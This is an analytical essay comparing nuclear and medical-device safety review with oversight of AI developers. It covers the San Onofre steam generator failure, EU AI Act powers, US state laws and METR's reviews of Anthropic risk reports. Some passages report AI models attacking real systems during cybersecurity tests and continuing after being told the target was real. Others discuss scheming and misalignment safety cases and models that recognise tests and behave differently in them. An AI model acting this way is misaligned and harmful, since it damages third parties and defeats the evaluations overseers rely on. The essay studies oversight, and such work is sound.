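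The rule gives no number for "more than minimal". Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an accident's calculated radiation dose may generally rise by up to a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit. If the limit is 25 rem and the calculated dose is 5, a change may add up to 2 rem. The next change may add up to a tenth of what is left, or 1.8 rem. After ten such changes the dose would be about 18 rem, without the NRC having reviewed any of them in advance. Few plants would use up their margin this way, and tighter guidelines apply to some accidents.

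The eighth criterion prevents a licensee from making a margin look larger by switching to a less cautious method without improving the plant. A licensee may alter part of a method only if the results stay "conservative or essentially the same", and may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. When the NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999, it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" with methods that gave less cautious results, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It rewrote the rule partly because licensees had applied the older criteria inconsistently (Federal Register, 1999).

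The licensee has to write down why a change needs no licence amendment and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. It sends the NRC short summaries of its evaluations at least every 24 months, so the staff may first read about a change two years after the licensee made it. NRC inspectors also check some evaluations at the plant. Entergy used such an evaluation to conclude that the gas pipeline at Indian Point did not need the NRC's approval.

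### Approving a method or a design once

When an applicant cites an approved topical report, NRC staff are not supposed to review the method again, but they still check that the applicant meets the conditions of the approval and that the method suits the plant. A reviewer who doubts the method must promptly tell managers, who then consider the NRC's backfitting rules. Those rules restrict when the agency can impose new requirements on someone who already holds an approval.

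In May 2026, for example, NRC staff issued their final evaluation of a topical report on the stability of the BWRX-300, six weeks before they finished the Clinch River review. A later buyer of the same reactor can cite the topical report too.

The staff can justify the time to examine a method closely if 20 plants will use it. But an error they miss then affects all 20, and later reviewers have been told not to recheck the method, so the plants' own error reports become the main way to find the error.

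Design certification applies the same idea to most of a plant. The NRC writes the certified design into its regulations, and a company that wants to build the reactor has to justify mainly the site and any departures from the design. Even without a certificate, a design similar to one already reviewed takes less work to review. The NRC says a second construction permit review for a Hermes test reactor took 60% fewer resources than the first and finished in ten months, because the two designs were very similar.

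#### The AP1000 renewal

The AP1000's certificate no longer accurately described the plants that Westinghouse's customers were building. The NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments during construction and start-up of the two AP1000s at Vogtle, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). A new applicant using the old certificate might have had to request many of the same changes again.

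In March 2026, Westinghouse asked the NRC to renew the certificate with a revised design that included them. The existing certificate was not close to expiring, because the NRC had extended all design certifications to 40 years in 2025. Westinghouse therefore needed an exemption from the rule on when a company may apply. The NRC had granted the exemption by July, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026).

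The NRC accepted the request on 27 April and planned to finish the safety evaluation by 31 August. By 14 October, about five and a half months after accepting the request, it had renewed the certificate through 2066. The US460 review had taken 22 months, but it covered a new design, whereas much of the AP1000 revision consisted of changes the NRC had already approved.

The revision also included "Tier 2 departures", which are changes to the less tightly controlled part of the certified design. A licensee can make many of these after a screening similar to the one in section 50.59. The NRC's licensing reviewers presumably examined some of these changes for the first time during the renewal.

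The NRC also plans faster reviews of applications that will use the new certificate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to leverage previous approvals for large LWRs* (2026). One may be from Fermi America, which wants to build four AP1000s in Texas. These applicants will still need approval for their sites, and they will save less time if they depart from the certified design. Differences also limit the time saved by reusing data from military and Energy Department reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants who do this must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

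### Agreeing future changes in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, the manufacturer has to decide whether each significant change needs a new submission. This works poorly for AI-enabled software, which the manufacturer may want to retrain whenever new patient data arrive. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

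The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan must describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software to work with another brand of scanner. A plan to improve the software in whatever way seems useful would be too vague. The plan must also explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and tell users about the update, and it must state the results the new version has to achieve. It must assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

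An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before Congress wrote the procedure into law. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and specialists judged nearly 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA also accepted a plan for later changes to the algorithms, which specified how a new version would be tested and what criteria it would have to meet.

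Whether a change passes can depend on how many cases it is tested on. Suppose a plan for software that detects a disease on X-rays requires the manufacturer to be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of cases. A retrained version that finds 930 of 1,000 cases passes, because the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. If it finds 93 of 100, it has the same score but fails, because the margin is about five points.

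The manufacturer also needs a fixed point of comparison. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could make the software ten points worse without breaking the plan. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised would prevent this. The dose allowance in the nuclear screening rule has the same weakness, because the licensee measures each increase from the latest calculated dose.

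With a plan, the FDA sees the manufacturer's tests before any results, so the manufacturer can't pick a convenient test afterwards. But the FDA has to judge the tests without knowing exactly what the new version will be like. If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, the plan probably has no test for it.

### San Onofre: the new steam generators

The most expensive dispute over the nuclear screening rule concerned San Onofre, a plant on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its operator, Southern California Edison, decided to replace the two ageing steam generators in each of Units 2 and 3. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin, U-shaped tubes and boils the water outside them. The water inside the tubes is radioactive, so a hole in one can let radioactive material out of the reactor system.

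Edison ordered the replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. They had to fit into the same space and do the same job, but their design was different. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the tubes were made of a different alloy. Mitsubishi also removed a supporting column from the middle and changed the tube supports. In 2004, an Edison manager wrote to Mitsubishi that the new generators would not be like-for-like replacements, and in 2005 he warned that a design flaw could cause tube wear with disastrous results.

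Edison nevertheless concluded under section 50.59 that it did not need prior approval for the new design as a whole. It did request amendments for related changes to the technical specifications, and the NRC approved them in 2009. Unit 2 restarted with its new generators in 2010 and Unit 3 in early 2011.

On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3 had run for less than a year, operators detected a leak from one of its tubes and shut down the reactor. The leak was small, about 75 gallons a day, and any release of radioactive material was far below the legal limits. But when Edison tested other tubes under high pressure, eight of them failed. More than 300 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against neighbouring tubes. Unit 2, which was already shut down for refuelling, had two tubes with this kind of wear.

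#### What the computer program got wrong

Steam and water flowing past a tube make it vibrate. Above a critical flow speed, the flow adds energy faster than damping removes it, so the vibration grows. Engineers divide the calculated flow speed by the critical speed, and the ratio must stay below 1.

Mitsubishi had calculated the flow with its own program, FIT-III. NRC inspectors compared the results with those of another program, ATHOS, and found that FIT-III had underpredicted the speed of the steam and water by a factor of three to four. With an error that large, a tube calculated to be at 40% of its critical speed could be at 120% to 160%. The steam around the upper tubes was also drier than Mitsubishi had predicted, which left less liquid to damp the vibration.

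Flat metal bars between the tubes stopped them from swinging out of the plane of their U shape, but little except friction against the bars kept them from vibrating within that plane. Mitsubishi had made the parts for Unit 3 more precisely than those for Unit 2, so the bars in Unit 3 pressed less firmly on the tubes. This probably explains why Unit 3, the newer unit, wore out faster.

#### The closure

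In October 2012, Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at 70% power for five months and then inspect it. The staff responded with a series of requests for additional information (RAIs). In one, they pointed out that the licence required the tubes to hold at every normal power level, including 100%, and asked how Edison met that requirement. Edison offered a full-power analysis and later asked for an amendment that would limit Unit 2 to 70%.

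In May 2013, an NRC licensing board sided with the environmental group Friends of the Earth and ruled that the NRC's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which gave the public a right to request a hearing. Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would close both units permanently because it did not know when or whether it could restart them. The NRC later cited Edison for failing to ensure that Mitsubishi's design calculations were adequate.

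The NRC's inspector general reported in October 2014 on how the agency had overseen Edison's use of the screening rule. NRC inspectors had examined Edison's evaluation in 2009 but missed its weaknesses, including conclusions that Edison had not properly supported. As a result, the NRC had no assurance that Edison was right to proceed with the design without an amendment. The inspector general also found that staff made little use of the reports in which licensees summarise their changes.

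### Would a full review have caught the error?

Friends of the Earth and its consultant Arnie Gundersen, a former nuclear engineer, argued that Edison had changed so much that it should have applied for an amendment, and that NRC specialists would then have questioned the design before anyone built it. The 2012 comparison with ATHOS supports them because it could have been run without a leak. A reviewer who had run it several years earlier would have had good reason to send an RAI about the difference in speeds.

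Mitsubishi's own investigation suggests otherwise. It found that the industry had checked only for vibration out of the plane of the U, because nobody had seen vibration in that plane in a working nuclear steam generator of this type. Even with the higher speeds from ATHOS, the tubes would have passed the usual check. Reviewers would also have needed a reason to examine the flow calculation. An amendment review focuses on whether the plant still meets its safety limits, and the staff might well have left the detailed design of the tubes to Edison and its supplier.

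One senior NRC official told the inspector general's investigators that the agency could not have licensed the generators as designed. That is probably true if the agency had known about the flaw, but its reviewers might not have found it.

A full review would have improved the odds of catching the design problem, though I doubt they would have been much better than even. The new generators met several of the NRC's present criteria for an independent recalculation because they had new features and were important to safety. But a reviewer who looked only for the familiar kind of vibration could have seen the difference in speeds and still accepted the design.

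The screening rule may also have done harm before any review could begin. According to Mitsubishi's investigation, its designers knew that the generators would contain drier steam than earlier models and considered changes to reduce the problem. They rejected each change because it had unacceptable consequences, including, for some changes, that they could have made the generators harder to justify under section 50.59. Critics in Congress took this as evidence that the companies had put avoiding a review ahead of safety. Edison and Mitsubishi denied that they had knowingly accepted a defective design. Even on their account, the rule gave the designers a reason to stay close to the old generators on paper, even when a change might have made the design safer.

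### Looser screening

The NRC is now giving licensees more freedom to screen their own changes. In June 2026, it issued RG 1.261, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had already developed a method of the same name for advanced reactors whose safety reports rely heavily on risk estimates. The usual criteria fit such reactors awkwardly because they assume a fixed list of accidents.

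In July, the NRC proposed two amendments to section 50.59. The first would let licensees use a plant's risk model to show that a change increased the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application. The licensee would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. The other six criteria would stay the same.

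The second change would let a licensee adopt a new method of analysis without prior review if the NRC had approved the licensee's programme for checking that kind of method against data and estimating the uncertainty. The NRC would then review how a licensee tests its models rather than each new model. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages licensees from replacing old computer programs with more accurate ones. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed on 31 August.

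A risk model would probably not have helped at San Onofre, because its developers would have had no reason to include a vibration that nobody expected. A good testing programme might have helped, since comparing FIT-III with measurements or with ATHOS could have exposed the wrong speeds. But under the proposal, such programmes would be voluntary and each company would choose which models to cover, so design software like FIT-III could be left out.

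## Who reviews AI developers' safety documents now?

AI developers have even more freedom to judge their own changes than plant owners have under the NRC's screening rule. No law in the United States or the European Union requires them to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. The largest developers still write long documents about the dangers of their models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand these documents and ask questions about them. A few outside groups also read them, but only with the developers' permission.

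### What do developers write?

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will test its models for, and what the developer will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. A system card describes a new model and its test results, and usually comes out with the model. A risk report covers a developer's most capable models together, including any it uses only internally, and assesses how much danger they pose.

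Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes all three. Its framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic promises in the current version to produce a risk report every three to six months, but only to "work towards" outside review of these reports. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes, whereas the NRC judges applicants against rules and a review plan that the applicants did not write.

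Reviewers of a reactor's cladding temperature know before they open the calculation that the limit is 2,200 °F, but reviewers of an AI developer's safety documents may have no such limit to check against. In one trial described in the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, experts used the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody knew what score would have reached the threshold.

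Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment it knows about. Each claim has supporting sub-claims and evidence, which makes the argument close to a safety case. Anthropic also lists the argument's limitations and includes a review by Claude, which is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

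In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. It also disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed for eleven months.

### What can the European Commission demand?

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, keep documentation and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

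Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may talk to the developer before sending the request. The procedure resembles an NRC request for additional information (RAI), which also includes a cited rule and a clarification call, but the Act sets no standard deadline such as 30 days. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

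If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission has an advantage over the NRC because an AI evaluator can run the actual model, while NRC staff can only simulate a reactor that nobody has built. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already runs such tests with developers' agreement. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute was testing Mythos 5 on a simulated network in July 2026 when the model tried to attack a real software project. The institute found that the model carried on even when told that its target was a real person, which no reviewer could have learned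 from a document written before the test.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request, refusing access to a model or giving a misleading answer.

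#### Does release have to wait for the report?

Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks they assessed, what they did about them, and why they think it acceptable to proceed. The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, while the public may get only a summary.

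The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For a model released on 5 October 2026, the full report could arrive on 26 October, when millions of people might already have been using the model for three weeks.

Even if the report arrives on time, the developer can decide to release the model without waiting for anyone to read it. The Commission can challenge that decision afterwards, but it does not accept the report for review, as the NRC does with an application, or issue a safety evaluation.

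### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission began asking formal questions within about ten weeks of getting its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

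The Commission consulted its scientific panel on 9 October and then sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

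By early December, the Commission had the answers but had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to start proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The two companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. That is a broad reading of the Act, and a court may have to decide whether it is correct. If the companies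 won, the Commission would have little power over a model until its release, even though some of the worst known incidents happened during testing.

The questions also put less pressure on the companies than an RAI would. Oklo could not build its reactor until it satisfied the NRC, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling their models while they answered. The risk of a large fine still gives them good reason to reply carefully. Outsiders can read most RAIs and the answers to them, but the Commission has published neither its questions nor the replies.

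### What do American laws require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

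California also requires developers to submit some information that the public doesn't see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the maximum EU fine.

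New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, but developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later dropped that ban.

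Neither state requires approval before release, and Congress may override parts of both laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, as saying that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would do so.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both models. Kumari reports that the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, and it restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations. For those few weeks, the government had much the same power as a regulator withholding a licence, but it was using trade law, which does not require a developer to submit a safety argument or officials to publish an evaluation of one.

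### METR's October review

The most detailed outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its publications list.

The earlier reviews included something like audit questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, as well as internal files, and let it interview staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to cover them. This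 process was much like a request for additional information (RAI), except that Anthropic could have refused to change anything.

METR's review of the misalignment section in the August 2026 report was lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check Anthropic's description of its monitoring against the logs or code, much as if a nuclear regulator had reviewed an application without auditing the supporting files.

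Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. An NRC reviewer might similarly accept a reactor because it is too small to do much damage, without being convinced by its cooling system. That reasoning would be sound, but it would not apply to a larger reactor.

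Jurkovic and colleagues were harsher about the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they were right, a finding of low risk is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the same methods might have produced the same finding for a more dangerous model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The public version of Anthropic's own report, however, had important redactions. The reviewers saw examples missing from that version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read all 186 pages would have overestimated it.

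### More access, more redactions

Two weeks later, METR published a review of another section of the same report, about the risk that AI speeds up its own development. This time it had much more information. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to AI itself.

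METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, and it removed some. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR acknowledged Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The October review had contained nothing to redact because its reviewers had seen only the report. A reviewer with more access reaches better-founded conclusions but may be able to publish less of the evidence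 for them.

A few days after METR's November review, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded in the system card that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's findings. Anthropic could respond that METR's estimate of the speed-up referred to a newer internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. An NRC reviewer would have put this question in an RAI and waited for the answer before recommending approval, but nobody could make Anthropic answer it before the release.

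### Reviewers inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

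Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot block METR's reports and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

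Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR does. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI started with a stricter arrangement. In July and August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could read code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept the laptops on its premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI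 could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

The terms improved in November, when OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each of the four works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. "Confidential" could cover far more than Anthropic's categories, so a lot depends on how often OpenAI redacts. Assessors may also have trouble finding problems outside the agreed scope, which is the same drawback as the restricted reading room in the 2025 Framatome audit.

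Companies have some reason to be careful with their files. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Nuclear vendors are careful for similar reasons, but the NRC keeps an unredacted report of each audit. If Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, public authorities might have no such record.

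### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic.

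METR's funding is less worrying. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies for its reviews, although they give it free use of their models. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Gyges also wrote before the autumn reviews, and a reviewer eager to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence far from adequate.

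His point about authority is harder to answer. The NRC charges applicants for its reviews, so it depends on the industry's money more directly than METR does. But an applicant that dislikes the NRC's questions can't end the review and build the reactor anyway.

Even a reviewer without authority can lead a company to check its own work. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. This is only one case, but it supports the idea that people find errors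 when they prepare files for an outsider, and does so more directly than the Danish tax experiment.

### Who has which power?

The bodies that review AI developers have the NRC's three main powers in different combinations:

| Reviewer | Can it read internal files? | Can it demand answers? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, for comparison | Yes, in audits | Yes, through RAIs | Yes, by not approving |
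| European Commission | Yes, and it can test the model | Yes, with fines | Not in advance, but it can order a model's withdrawal |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Mostly only what developers must publish or report | Not routinely, though the state can sue over violations | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, nearly as freely as staff | No, it can only ask | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, within an agreed scope | No, they can only ask | No |

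At the NRC, a reviewer who reads a worrying file can also write the request for additional information (RAI) about it. In AI, METR's staff see the most files but can't compel anyone to explain them. European Commission officials have that power, but they may not know which file to ask about.

The Commission could narrow this gap by using Article 92 to appoint outside experts who already know how AI companies work. The Act requires these experts to be independent of every AI developer, so researchers who work inside Anthropic on an Anthropic laptop might not qualify.

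## Would audits and information requests work for frequent AI model releases?

An AI developer might replace a model before answering a regulator's questions about it, even if the regulator could read the developer's files, demand answers and stop a release. Suppose the regulator followed NRC practice for each model. It would issue an audit plan 14 days in advance, spend 14 days on the audit (an assumed length), and then give the developer 30 days to answer formal questions. Done one after another, these steps would take 58 days, not counting the time staff need to write their findings.

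Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google introduced one of them, Argon, on 1 October. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app on 18 November, as Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) also reports. If a regulator had issued its audit plan the day Argon came out, Google's answers would have been due on 28 November, ten days after Neon replaced Argon.

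The regulator could save a lot of this time, because reviewers read files for only 14 of the 58 days and the other 44 are notice and waiting. If it gave one standing notice for all models and allowed a week for answers, they would arrive after 21 days. METR (2026) completed a full cycle within a month. It reviewed an Anthropic report dated 11 February on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version on 3 March, and published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

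But developers may need some of the waiting time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4. The report took about six months and came out long after the model. Most of the later work went into finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would react, which meant talking to hundreds of people. Bowman expected later reports to go faster because they could build on the first.

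### What carries over with little change

NRC reviewers draft their findings first and then ask about the holes. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case suggests how this could work for AI. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the clear structure of the argument but could not tell exactly what it covered. Four of the gaps they found would convert easily into questions:

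| Gap in the safety case | Question a regulator could send |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | How many deaths, or how large a loss, count as severe? |
| The "AI model" may or may not include tools, memory and guardrails | Which system did you test, and which will people use? |
| "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | Who will use the model, for what, and who will supervise it? |
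| Nothing says when the argument stops being valid | Which test result would make you withdraw it? |

The reviewers had to decide for themselves what counted as a severe incident, and they chose one that caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had no formal way to make it supply missing information.

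Reviewers of AI models can also read confidential material, as safety regulators do. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

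AI lacks an equivalent of the NRC's rule that everything the staff rely on must go on the docket. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which is a start. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

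That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them out of an official record that a court or a later reviewer could open. A regulator could hold the full evidence in a closed docket and publish a list of its contents, although thieves would have good reason to attack the docket.

Continuous audit probably suits AI even better than it suits reactors. TVA's design changed little during the 37 weeks of the Clinch River audit. An AI developer may change its models, tests and monitoring every week, and an auditor who asks questions weekly has some chance of keeping up with those changes.

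### What has no settled equivalent

An NRC reviewer would cite a rule before each of the four questions in the table, but for AI there is often no rule specific enough to cite. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about keeping control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A regulator could choose a passing score, but it would not yet have a basis comparable to the experiments with hot cladding that support the 2,200 °F limit.

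The closest equivalent of a validated computer code is a test that reliably predicts how a model will behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't test every situation and that models may recognise a test. OpenAI studied models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test checks for. It was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Even so, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use.

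The test ranked the models fairly well but misjudged how often they would misbehave. A regulator could use it to check that a new model is no worse than one it has already approved, but it would be much less useful for checking a model against a fixed limit.

Such tests also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a setting one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next. Westinghouse could rely on old cooling experiments because water still behaves as it did when they were run.

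### How reviewable are AI safety cases?

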